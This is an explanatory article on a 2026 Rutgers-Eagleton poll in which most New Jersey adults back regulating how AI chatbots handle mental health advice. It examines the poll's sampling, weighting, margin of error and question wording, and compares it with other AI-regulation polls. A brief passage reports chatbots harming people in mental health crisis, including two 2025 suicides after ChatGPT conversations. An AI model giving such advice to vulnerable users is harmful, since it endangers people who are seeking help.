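# The Rutgers-Eagleton study of public support for regulating chatbot mental health advice in New Jersey

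## The study and what it reported

Nearly six in ten adults in New Jersey support regulating how AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, interact with people who seek mental health advice. Among adults who had already used AI on mental health topics, nearly three-fourths support regulation. Researchers at Rutgers University reported both results in the journal *Health Affairs Scholar*, and the university announced them in late July 2026. Legislators across the United States are writing rules for chatbots, but New Jersey's had not passed any on mental health advice when the study came out.

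### Who did the study, and when

Elizabeth Stone, the lead author, is an assistant professor of psychiatry at Rutgers Robert Wood Johnson Medical School and a core member of the university's Center for Health Services Research. Her co-author, Rachel Topazian, works at the Center for Bioethics and Humanities at the University of Colorado. The Eagleton Center for Public Interest Polling, the Rutgers unit that runs the statewide Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, conducted the polling. Ashley Koning directs the center.

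The Eagleton Center surveyed 1,568 adults from March 27 to March 30, 2026. It reached them through the Garden State Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited New Jersey adults that it shares with the survey firm SSRS. The center reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 percentage points for the full sample.

The survey covered several subjects besides chatbots. In April the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll (2026) published ratings of Governor Mikie Sherrill's first 100 days, along with opinions of the state's two senators and of President Trump, from a poll with the same panel, four days and 1,568 adults. A second Rutgers-Eagleton Poll release (2026) used that survey for questions about the economy and satisfaction with government. This breadth mostly strengthens the chatbot result, because people who agree to a general poll about state affairs have not selected themselves for an interest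 in AI or mental health, as they might have for a survey advertised on either subject. The drawback is that a questionnaire covering so many subjects has less room for follow-up questions on each one.

The public first heard about the chatbot answers four months later. Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, dates the university's announcement to July 29, 2026. On August 11, Stone discussed the findings on a New Jersey television program, which Thrunk (2026) summarized in a few lines in *New Jersey and A.I. Regulation*. Between those dates, outlets mainly reused the announcement. Insurance Journal's *6 in 10 New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* reprints it almost whole, SSRS posted a shortened version, and WRNJ Radio, a local station, rewrote it as *Rutgers study finds most New Jerseyans support regulating AI chatbots for mental health*. They all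 give the same two results because they took them from the same source, so their agreement is not an independent check.

### The two results

The announcement itself is Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health*. It contains two findings from the poll:

- Of all adults in the sample, nearly 6 in 10 support regulating how AI chatbots interact with users seeking mental health advice.
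- Of those who had used AI on mental health topics in the past (the "prior users"), nearly three-fourths support regulating the use of AI in the context of mental health.

Prior users are part of the full sample, and their answers raise the overall figure. Support among other residents must therefore be somewhat lower than that figure, and the gap between prior users and other residents must be wider than the gap between the two published figures. Rutgers Health does not report how many prior users were in the sample, which is needed to calculate how much wider.

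The two findings also differ slightly in how they describe what people support. One concerns how chatbots interact with people who want advice, while the other concerns the use of AI in the context of mental health, which could include a psychiatrist's note-taking software or an insurer's screening tool. Stone gives a third version, that most adults would support "some state regulation" of how chatbots respond to people in these moments. This version specifies that the state would do the regulating, and the word "some" makes it easier to agree with. WRNJ Radio also used "state regulation". These are probably all loose paraphrases of a single question, but Rutgers Health does not reproduce the question, and such differences in wording can move a poll result by several points.

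The Rutgers Health announcement gives only rounded figures for both results. It does not list the answer options, so a reader cannot tell whether the people outside the "nearly 6 in 10" opposed regulation, had no view, or picked some middle option. It also does not break the results down by age, party, education or any other characteristic.

The public announcement gives only the top-line result for the chatbot question. Koning's team reported much more detail in the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026), an October release from a later survey of 1,004 adults. They found that 72% of residents oppose a data center in their own town (54% strongly and 18% somewhat) and 21% favor one, and they compared Democrats, independents and Republicans. That breakdown lets readers separate firm opinion from mild preference.

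Koning said the July numbers "don't leave much ambiguity" and that New Jerseyans have formed a "remarkably clear and unified view." A majority did express support, since a figure close to 60% stays above half even after subtracting the margin of error. But "unified" is harder to accept when more than four in ten respondents did not express support. In October, speaking about AI in general, Koning said that people's opinions vary a great deal with the subject and wording of the question. Both remarks can be true, since people may hold a settled opinion on one narrow matter and scattered ones on the rest. Still, the October remark seems to me the better guide to interpreting a single rounded percentage when the announcement omits the question asked.

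### Three kinds of chatbot

New Jersey residents might have had very different programs in mind. *Chatbot-delivered mental health support*, a survey of American college students, defines chatbots as computer programs that simulate conversation with human users. That definition includes software from long before the current boom, such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which could play the part of a psychotherapist. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, sorts the programs by how they work. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree written in advance by its designers, while a retrieval-based one uses the user's message and its context to determine the most suitable response. The AI chatbots at issue in New Jersey run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to compose a reply word by word. Because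 the reply isn't written in advance, nobody can check it before the user reads it.

For regulation, what a company offers its chatbot for matters at least as much as how it works.

A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, is not sold by its maker for mental health care, but people can still ask it for mental health advice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, notes that people increasingly discuss mental health concerns with such tools, although the developers did not design them for counseling.

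A *purpose-built mental health chatbot* is one that a company designs and offers for emotional support or therapy. One example is Earkick, which Newsday describes as a mental health chatbot app. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), an account of a meeting held by the university's AI institute, links the growth of this market to the cost of therapy and a shortage of licensed clinicians that leaves even insured patients waiting for months.

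An *AI companion* simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. Replika is a well-known one. Friendship, role-playing and romance are among the uses that WXPR's *Wisconsin and Michigan researchers* (2026) lists, citing a report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 33% of teenagers use companions for social interaction. (The Rutgers poll covered adults only.)

These categories overlap. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* lists both Replika and the purpose-built Woebot as apps that their companies explicitly market for mental health support. The Steinberg Institute's *AI and mental health* discusses therapy chatbots and companions under one heading. A person can also treat ChatGPT as a companion, however OpenAI markets it. Rutgers Health's wording of the poll result refers to "AI chatbots" without distinguishing between types. The supporters could therefore include one respondent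 who pictured a therapy app marketed with medical promises and another who pictured a teenager confiding in ChatGPT at night.

### Why the researchers asked

Stone and her colleagues started from an estimate by KFF (2026), a nonprofit that studies health policy, that about one in six American adults turns to AI for mental health information or advice. KFF found that 16% had done so in the past year. It surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and published the results on March 25, two days before the New Jersey poll began.

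Rutgers Health paraphrases this a little loosely, as one in six adults using chatbots for information on symptoms and advice on coping skills. In KFF's data the 16% is the share who used AI for mental health at all. The particular uses were each less common:

| What adults used AI for in the past year | Share of all US adults |
|---|---|
| Any mental health information or advice | 16% |
| Looking up symptoms or general information on a condition | 11% |
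| Advice or coping skills | 11% |
| Understanding and comparing treatment options | 10% |
| Talking through personal concerns, as with a companion | 9% |
| Help deciding whether to seek professional care | 7% |

The uses overlap, but they are not equally risky. Looking up the symptoms of depression is close to what people have done with search engines for years. Talking through one's troubles with a program is different, and 9% of adults is a large number of people. The Rutgers study's prior users could include both kinds of user, but the announcement does not give the proportions.

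Use also varies by age, insurance status, and race or ethnicity. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had turned to AI for their mental health, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and older. Uninsured adults were more likely to have done so than insured adults (30% against 14%), and Black (21%) and Hispanic (19%) adults more likely than white adults (12%). KFF warns that these characteristics overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance. Only 42% of those who used AI for mental health said they had later followed up with a mental health professional.

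KFF asked people why they use AI for physical or mental health questions. Quick or immediate information was the most common reason, and 65% of users called it a major one. The cost of seeing a provider was named by 19%, while 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30.

One in six is a national estimate, and the share varies widely with who is surveyed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40% of surveyed students in Belgium had used AI chatbots for that purpose. KFF's figures for mental health users are based on 234 people, with a margin of error of 8 points. The Rutgers announcement gives no sample size for New Jersey's prior users, which makes "nearly three-fourths" the less certain of its two results.

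The second concern was harm, as Stone said that people in mental health crisis had come to "real harm" when they used generative AI for advice or support. The announcement cites two suicides in 2025 after which conversations with ChatGPT came to light. The researchers also pointed out that legislators around the country have introduced more than 400 bills on health-related uses of AI since 2025, yet New Jersey had no rules on the issue. Chatbot bills there were still in committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

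The researchers' one caveat was that further work has to examine how support differs with the type of regulation. This matters more than its place near the end of the announcement suggests, because regulation could mean a law that makes a chatbot tell users it is a machine or one that forbids it to offer therapy at all. Someone who finds the first law obviously right might well reject the second, particularly if a chatbot is the only help they can afford.

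## Whom the 1,568 respondents represent

The Eagleton Center surveyed 1,568 of New Jersey's more than seven million adults. How well they represent the rest depends on how they were recruited. Rutgers Health left most of the procedure out of its announcement, but the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *New Jerseyans Give Sherrill Solid Ratings at 100 Days, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it in a methods statement at the end. That April release on the governor drew on the same interviews.

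### From a mailing list to a survey

SSRS recruits members of the Garden State Panel from the Delivery Sequence File, the U.S. Postal Service's list of addresses it delivers to. The list covers 98% to 99% of the population. According to its brochure for clients, SSRS picks addresses from the list at random and mails each one an invitation with a unique password. One adult in the household can join, and gives SSRS personal details that it later uses to choose and weight samples.

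The main difference between a probability-based panel and an opt-in panel is that nobody can volunteer for the first. An opt-in panel fills with people who like surveys or want the rewards, and nobody knows what chance a given resident had of ending up in it. A margin of error has no sound basis without that information. The organizers of a probability-based panel know each resident's chance of being invited because they run the random draw. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *The Rutgers-Eagleton/SSRS Garden State Panel* says that bots and fraudulent respondents also have a much harder time getting in. The draw determines only who receives an invitation letter, though, and recipients can choose not to respond.

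The March survey was one wave of the Garden State Panel Omnibus, a quarterly online survey in which SSRS combines questions from several clients. A standard wave has 1,000 respondents, though clients can pay for more. SSRS set panelists' chances of selection to get enough respondents from each demographic group, and offered the questionnaire in English and Spanish.

The panel includes people who answer by telephone, but the Eagleton Center ran the March survey only on the web and left out "non-internet households", a label it also applies to people who have a connection but are unwilling to take surveys online. This exclusion especially matters in a poll about chatbots because people who are offline have rarely, if ever, used one, and the Rutgers researchers found less support for regulation among people without that experience. The published level of support may therefore be slightly too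 high.

The error is probably small, however. In a July survey of SSRS's national panel, which does include telephone respondents, 30 of 1,031 people (about 3%) answered by phone (SSRS, 2026). "Nearly 6 in 10" could mean 58%, for example. If the New Jersey survey missed a similar 3% of adults, and none of them would have supported regulation, support would fall from 58% to about 56%.

### Weighting the answers

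Compared with New Jersey's population, too many of the survey's respondents had been to graduate school and too few were young. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population.

SSRS first gives each respondent a base weight, which reflects the odds of selection. A person who lives alone is certain to be the adult chosen if the invitation reaches that address, while someone who shares a home with three other adults has one chance in four, and so must count for more. SSRS then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the state, mostly from the Census Bureau, on:

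- age, gender and education, in combination with one another
- race and ethnicity, including whether Hispanic respondents were born in the United States
- region, home ownership and the number of adults in the household
- frequency of internet use
- civic engagement
- recalled vote in the 2024 presidential election

Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so that no single interview has too much influence.

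The tables in the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll release show how much weighting changes the makeup of the sample. The average weights below are calculated from its figures; a weight of 1 would leave a group's share of the sample unchanged.

| Group | Interviews | Share of interviews | Share after weighting | Average weight | Margin of error for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 254 | 16% | 28% | 1.7 | ±7.1 points |
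| Graduate work | 546 | 35% | 25% | 0.7 | ±5.4 points |
| Aged 18–34 | 259 | 17% | 23% | 1.4 | ±7.4 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 431 | 27% | 26% | 0.9 | ±6.2 points |
| Black | 135 | 9% | 12% | 1.4 | ±10.1 points |
| Hispanic | 179 | 11% | 14% | 1.2 | ±9.5 points |

A respondent who stopped at high school thus counts, on average, about two and a half times as much as one with graduate training. This weighting corrects the sample only to the extent that the 254 people in the first row think like other New Jerseyans with the same schooling, and they may not, because they agreed to join a survey panel.

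The weighting includes civic engagement because people who join online panels tend to be more active in their communities than neighbors of the same age, race and education. On its national panel, SSRS counts people as civically engaged if they volunteered in the past year or talk or spend time with neighbors every day. In New Jersey, it also asks about volunteering and neighbors, then weights the answers to match a Census Bureau supplement on civic life. People who volunteer may well have more faith in public rules, or more opinions about them, so skipping this step could have distorted the answers on regulation in particular.

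Hispanic respondents make up 14% of the weighted sample in the table, but Hispanic residents are about a fifth of the state's population, including children, according to the Census Bureau. Weighting by ethnicity should have closed most of that gap. The trimming may have reopened it, or the Eagleton Center may sort people into its four racial and ethnic groups differently from the Census Bureau. The center doesn't explain the gap in its methods statement. The effect on the chatbot result would be small. If Hispanic adults differed from everyone else by 10 points on regulation, raising their share from 14% to 20% would move the overall figure by 0.6 points.

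### The margin of error

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It is calculated at 95% confidence, which means that if the Eagleton Center repeated the survey 100 times with new random samples, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure.

For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the formula is

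margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally quote that value for the whole survey. The formula then shortens to 0.98/√n. The square root of 1,568 is about 39.6, which gives a margin of 2.5 points.

The reported margin is 3.2 points, because weighting has a price. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on a few of them, and chance has more room to move it. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

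design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

The design effect is 1 if all the weights are equal. If half the respondents had a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, it would be 1.25, and the pollster would need 25% more interviews to reach the same precision as with equal weights. The Eagleton Center reports a design effect of 1.70 for the March survey. Dividing 1,568 by 1.70 gives an effective sample of about 922, meaning that the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 922 people. The margin of error is therefore 0.98/√922, or 3.2 points.

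A design effect of 1.70 is fairly ordinary. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* lists 1.81 for a wave of a national panel. SSRS's *Garden State Panel Omnibus Caregiving Survey* describes the next wave of the New Jersey survey, run in June, which had 1,006 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1 points. That implies a design effect of roughly 1.75. SSRS's national survey in July had a design effect of 1.23, so the New Jersey panel seems to need heavier correction than the larger national one.

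If "nearly 6 in 10" means 58%, the interval runs from about 55% to 61%, entirely above half. The interval would reach 50% only if the sample figure were 53.2% or lower, which is too low to call "nearly 6 in 10". Sampling error is therefore not a serious reason to doubt that a majority of the population surveyed would give the supportive answer to the question as asked. Margins are wider for smaller groups, as the table shows, and for prior users.

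### Errors outside the margin

The Eagleton Center warns that its margin of error covers only sampling error. A larger sample would not reduce the other possible errors it lists, including those from selection bias, non-response, question wording, question context, and inaccurate answers.

Non-response is the largest unknown. SSRS gives its clients response-rate calculations, but the Eagleton Center did not include any in its public methods statement, so similar panels are the best guide. In the July survey on its national panel, SSRS invited 1,926 members and 53.5% of them completed the questionnaire. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel, was 2.0%. NORC reports 7.7% for its survey. In 2023, two commercial panels that the federal government uses for health statistics had cumulative rates of 3.8% and 4.0%, according to *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity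 Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults*. The Garden State Panel's rate could be higher or lower than these, but most of the households that got a letter are probably not in the panel.

A low response rate biases a poll only to the extent that the people who answered differ, after weighting, from those who did not. Suppose that 2% of the adults SSRS originally tried to reach took part, and that 58% of them support regulation. For true support to be only 50%, just under 50% of the other 98% would have to support it. That is about eight points lower than among respondents of similar age, schooling, voting history and so on. A gap that large is possible, but it would need an explanation.

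SSRS tested the effect of extra follow-up when it recruited for its national panel in April and May 2024. It sent the usual three mailings to every sampled household, then followed up with a randomly chosen group by sending a paper questionnaire in a priority envelope and a last reminder, phoning, and writing again to people who had declined to join. The extra effort roughly doubled the share who joined and brought in more Hispanic adults born abroad and more people who seldom use the internet. After SSRS weighted the data to adjust for demographic differences, the two groups gave similar answers on most questions about attitudes and behavior. One exception was that the group with the extra follow-up was less likely to have voted in the last presidential election.

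This is mildly reassuring for the New Jersey result, because reluctant recruits mostly resembled willing ones. The Eagleton Center's weighting by recalled vote addresses at least part of the exception, since one of the groups it balances combines people who did not vote, are not registered now, or chose an unlisted candidate. But the experiment provides no evidence about the households that ignored all five mailings and the phone calls, which are the great majority.

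Taking repeated surveys can also change how panelists think or answer, which pollsters call panel conditioning. A panelist asked about state policy every few months may start to follow the news more closely, or may learn which answers get through a questionnaire fastest. This is probably a minor problem here, since the panel dates only from 2023 and few panelists can have faced earlier questions about chatbots and mental health.

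The other questions in the survey could matter a little more. The same respondents graded the governor on health care and seven other subjects, and answered questions about local news for another Rutgers-Eagleton Poll (2026) release. Someone who has just given a failing grade may be less willing to give the state a new responsibility. The Eagleton Center has not said where in the questionnaire the chatbot items came, so we can only guess at the direction of any such effect. The wording of the question could easily matter more than either factor.

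### Carrying the result to other states

Only people in New Jersey could receive an invitation, so the sample alone doesn't support claims about other states such as Pennsylvania or Texas. Those claims would need separate evidence that New Jerseyans think about AI much as other Americans do.

In the summer of 2025, the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 1,728 New Jersey residents and 5,139 adults across the country. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) reports that 74% of the New Jersey group had used at least one AI tool, compared with 68% nationally, and that 57% had used ChatGPT, compared with 49%. These differences are too small to make the state's opinions very different from the country's. Even if AI users were 20 points more supportive of regulation than everyone else, six extra users per hundred adults would raise a state's support by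 only about one point.

The same survey found that 59% of New Jerseyans favor strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks. That question was about AI in general and specified strict regulation, so the match with "nearly 6 in 10" may be a coincidence rather than confirmation.

Opinion on regulating AI varies by state in ways that are hard to predict from politics. In a survey of nearly 21,000 adults in all 50 states from April to June 2025, concern about too little oversight was strongest in Missouri and Washington, while concern about government overreach was strongest in New York and Tennessee, according to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*. A pollster might well have chosen New York as a stand-in for New Jersey, since the two states are neighbors and usually vote the same way. But the questions were about federal regulation of AI, according to the Shorenstein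 Center's *AI across America* (2025), and a New Yorker who distrusts the federal government on that subject could still want the state to set rules for therapy apps.

The best national evidence on chatbots and mental health comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. More Americans said that chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress than said that they help, although sizable shares were unsure. This makes it plausible that majorities in other states would also favor some regulation, but it doesn't show what percentage would, because a person can think chatbots are harmful and still not want the government to step in.

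## What it means to support regulation in a poll

People who tell a pollster that they support regulation are saying which side they favor. A parent who has worried about chatbots for a year can give the same answer as someone who first thought about them when the question appeared on the screen. A pollster has to ask separately how strongly people feel, how much the issue matters to them compared with others, what they would give up for regulation, and which law they would accept.

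### What the answer leaves out

The total share of people who support a policy can hide large differences in how strongly they support it. When the Eagleton Center asked the Garden State Panel about voter identification in September 2026, 63% strongly supported requiring photo ID to vote in person and another 19% somewhat supported it, according to Shore News Network's *82% of New Jersey Residents Support Voter ID, Rutgers Poll Finds*. Strong support was 95% among Republicans and 42% among Democrats.

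Supporting a rule is also different from making it a priority, since many people support rules that would never change their vote. In May 2026 Fox News (2026) asked registered voters how urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40% called it extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Those figures are high, but people can call many issues urgent when they don't have to choose between them. Closer to the New Jersey study, the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Most New Jersey Voters Say Government Should Address Health Care Affordability* (2026) found that majorities across party, gender and age see access to mental health services as a priority for elected officials. The implication for chatbots is unclear, because a voter who wants more access to care might want chatbots made safer or might resent a law that took one away.

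Support for regulation in general is also weak evidence of support for a particular law, because people judge a law against whatever they think the alternative is. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the polling and advocacy group AI Policy Institute, describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. When they had to choose between banning AI systems more powerful than today's and having no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, only 21% still chose the ban. Most voters mainly wanted some rules rather than none, though the first question alone would suggest that they wanted to halt AI development. New Jersey had no rules on chatbots and mental health advice in March, so some of the people who supported regulating them may have meant only that they wanted some rules.

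### How wording moves an answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in 1970s experiments, collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave a random half of one sample the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They gave the other half the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. If everyone had answered from a settled opinion, the two figures could not have added up to much more than 100%.

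Some of the highest figures in recent AI polls come from agree-or-disagree questions. In the AI Policy Institute survey, between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control, while support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in other formats. The gap could come from the different subjects rather than agreement bias, since an off switch for powerful AI may be more popular than a testing program. Support changed little for the one idea the institute tested in two similar forms. A formal review before release got 65% when voters were asked to support or oppose it, and 68% when they chose between it and a less strict approach.

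People tend to agree with statements that a poll puts to them. If the Eagleton Center asked New Jerseyans whether they "support or oppose" regulating chatbots, this bias should be smaller than with "agree or disagree", because the question names both sides. The panelists also answered online, with no interviewer to please. But if the center asked people to agree that the state should act, the bias could account for a few percentage points of the reported support.

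The answer choices also affect the result. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of a probability-based panel of 1,320 people said in June and July that the government has done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 22% said about the right amount. People in the last group are not opponents of regulation, and many would presumably choose "support" if the only choices were support and oppose, which would put the total well above 68%. The two kinds of question differ less on chatbot mental health advice in New Jersey, because anyone who supports regulating it there wants more regulation than the state has.

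Adding a moderate option can also pull people away from an answer they would otherwise give. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow data centers subject to guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) shows a similar pattern in an April poll of 642 registered voters in New Jersey. In that poll, 56% supported a ban in their own town and 22% opposed it. When asked to choose an approach for the state, only 35% wanted to discourage data centers altogether, while 46% preferred to encourage them under strict regulations. The change from "my town" to "New Jersey" surely explains part of that drop, but it's hard to believe that it explains all of it.

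#### The undecided

Many poll respondents who would choose "don't know" will give an opinion if the pollster doesn't offer that option. Schuman and Presser asked about a farm-trade bill that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer a "don't know" option, compared with about 10% when the interviewer did. Chatbots are far better known than that bill, but most people have probably never considered how a state might regulate what a chatbot tells a depressed user.

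The number of undecided people also depends on how hard the question is. Only 1% of the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel were unsure whether the government has done too little about AI. In the spring, 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in writing the rules that most of the public wants.

How a pollster counts undecided respondents can change a result more than most changes in wording. Shore News Network's *Mikie Sherrill's Approval Holds at 44%* describes a question from the Eagleton Center's September survey about how the governor had handled an investigation of her lieutenant governor. Of all residents, 68% said she had handled it very or somewhat well and 19% were unsure. Among residents with an opinion, the share was 83%, or 15 points higher. Rutgers Health describes its chatbot result as a share of New Jersey adults, which suggests that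 the researchers included undecided respondents in the total. If so, "nearly 6 in 10" is the more cautious way to report support.

That survey also included an accidental test of wording, because the lieutenant governor resigned during the interviews and the pollsters rewrote the question. Before the change, 34% answered "very well" and 33% "somewhat well"; afterwards, 38% and 30% did. The difference was not statistically significant, though with a sample of about 1,000 split in two, only a large difference would have been detectable. People seem to have had a firm enough view of that affair that the details of the question didn't matter much.

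#### Naming the cost

When a poll question mentions only the benefit of a regulation, people can support it without weighing the drawbacks. Stockton University's *Children's Online Safety Polling Results*, based on a poll of 642 New Jersey voters, lists 93% in favor of stronger default privacy standards for minors and 88% in favor of warning labels on content that may harm children's mental health. Neither proposal mentioned a drawback. Support was lower, at 75%, for stronger regulations "even if they limit some online freedoms". A memo by Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a Gallup survey with a similar difference. In it, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI develops more slowly. The questions being compared also differ in subject, so the exact gaps mean little, but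 they suggest that most support remains when a question names a drawback, though some is lost.

Hearing arguments against regulation tests a respondent's support more than reading half a sentence about a drawback. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. The researchers briefed respondents on AI systems that make decisions in areas such as health care and hiring, then presented arguments for and against regulation. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, such as the claim that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. After considering both sides, 79% favored making such systems pass a government test before use.

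More than a third of these respondents must have found both sides convincing, which reflects either open-mindedness or another form of agreement bias. The survey had no comparison group that skipped the arguments, so it can't show how many minds they changed. The briefing may also have tilted answers toward regulation, because respondents read in the Program for Public Consultation (2025) questionnaire that people have used AI to spread misinformation, make deceptive videos and steal private data. But experts from both sides had reviewed the material for balance. The survey is still decent evidence that support for regulating AI does not collapse when people read arguments against it.

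The downsides of regulation in all these questions are slower innovation, weaker growth or lost freedom online. With mental health chatbots, the most serious objection is that a strict rule might leave people who can't get a therapist with nobody to talk to. Respondents who don't care about AI companies' profits might hesitate over that, so the results above don't show how the New Jersey majority would respond to it.

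### The same public, asked other questions

Other polls on AI regulation found support ranging from 43% to 80%, probably mostly because they asked different questions. The widest gap is between two surveys of about 1,000 registered voters each, conducted two months apart. Fox News asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and 80% chose protection. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it is riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead, and 43% called limited regulation the bigger risk.

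Part of this 37-point gap arises because 23% of respondents in the Napolitan poll were not sure, while almost everyone in the Fox poll took a side. Among those who took a side, the pro-regulation shares are 57% and 81%, a gap of 24 points. Much of the rest may be due to China, which sounds much more alarming than a loss of innovation.

Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, published in December 2025, reports that 59% of New Jerseyans favored strict regulation of AI that year, but gives only the supportive half of the question. The National AI Opinion Monitor, which ran that survey, ran a national one a year later. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives both halves of the national question. In that survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% favored minimal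 regulation to promote innovation. If the project kept its wording, New Jerseyans were also choosing between two positions, each with a reason attached. "Strict" is a stronger term than the "some" in Stone's summary of the chatbot question, so one would expect the chatbot question to draw more than 59% support, but it apparently did not. Perhaps people are less sure about chatbot mental health advice than about AI in general, or perhaps the question was less mild than Stone's summary. The samples also differ, because the project recruited its national respondents without random selection.

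| Poll | Who answered, and when | Choice offered | For more or stricter rules | Against | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 US registered voters, March 2026 | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 23% not sure |
| Rutgers University | 5,154 US adults, July 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | 16% neither |
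| Stockton University | 642 New Jersey voters, April 2026 | Technology companies: more regulation to protect the public, or less to promote growth | 68% | 22% | 8% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% | 8% | 22% right amount |
| Fox News | 1,002 US registered voters, May 2026 | Priority: protecting the public interest, or promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | About 1% |

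The 2025 New Jersey survey also found more support for a specific measure than for regulation in general. While 59% wanted strict regulation, 85% said companies should disclose whether users are dealing with AI or a human. Disclosure costs companies little and is easy to picture, and it's hard to think of a good reason to oppose it. The statement also didn't mention a law, so some of the 85% may want companies to do this without the state forcing them.

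#### Which government?

Stone describes the result as support for state regulation, and support for a state role depends heavily on the verb in the question. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on AI, 15% chose the states and 52% the federal government. In the Fox News poll, 39% said state governments should have a great deal of responsibility for the issue. Rutgers University found that 51% of New Jerseyans want both federal and state governments involved. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 70% would let states regulate, 50% only until Congress acts and 20% indefinitely.

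A politician could truthfully cite a poll in which 15% of Americans favor the states, or one in which 70% do. The figures are compatible because a person can want the federal government to lead and still want their state to act in the meantime. Stone's phrase "some state regulation" is closest to the questions about whether states should be involved or be allowed to regulate. It does not imply that New Jerseyans prefer a state law to a federal one.

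#### Harm and regulation

None of those questions mentioned mental health. Pew Research Center (2026) did, in June, when it asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support:

| Answer | Support with loneliness | Support with depression | Support with stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots do more to hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| Chatbots do more to help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
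| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

The Pew result on depression seems to differ from the spring wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey mostly because more people in the Pew survey were unsure. In the Annenberg survey, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on mental health and well-being over the next ten years, and 14% were unsure, compared with 33% in the Pew survey. Among people who gave a definite answer, 56% expected a negative effect in the Annenberg survey and 54% saw more harm than help in the Pew survey. The closeness of these two figures is probably partly coincidence, since AI could affect well-being by taking people's jobs as much as by talking to them.

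Nearly 60% of New Jersey residents want chatbots regulated, but if opinion in the state resembles national opinion, about 36% think chatbots do more harm than good for people with depression. Even if all of that 36% support regulation, more than a third of the supporters must be unsure about the harm, see no net harm, or think chatbots do more to help. These views are consistent with wanting regulation. People want rules for medicines they believe in, and being unsure whether a product is safe is a fairly good reason to want someone to check it. A legislator therefore shouldn't take the New Jersey majority as evidence that most residents think chatbots do more harm than good.

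### A "clear and unified" view

Koning describes the New Jersey result as a "remarkably clear and unified view", and the evidence supports "clear" better than "unified". She points out that the issue "barely existed a few years ago". Many people would probably have no opinion on most new and technical subjects, so it is notable that a majority settled on one answer. National opinion on regulating AI has also held fairly steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, and the share of the full sample saying "too little" went from 65% to 68% in four months, a change within the margin of error. Over the same period, opposition to data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which shows that public opinion on AI can change in that time.

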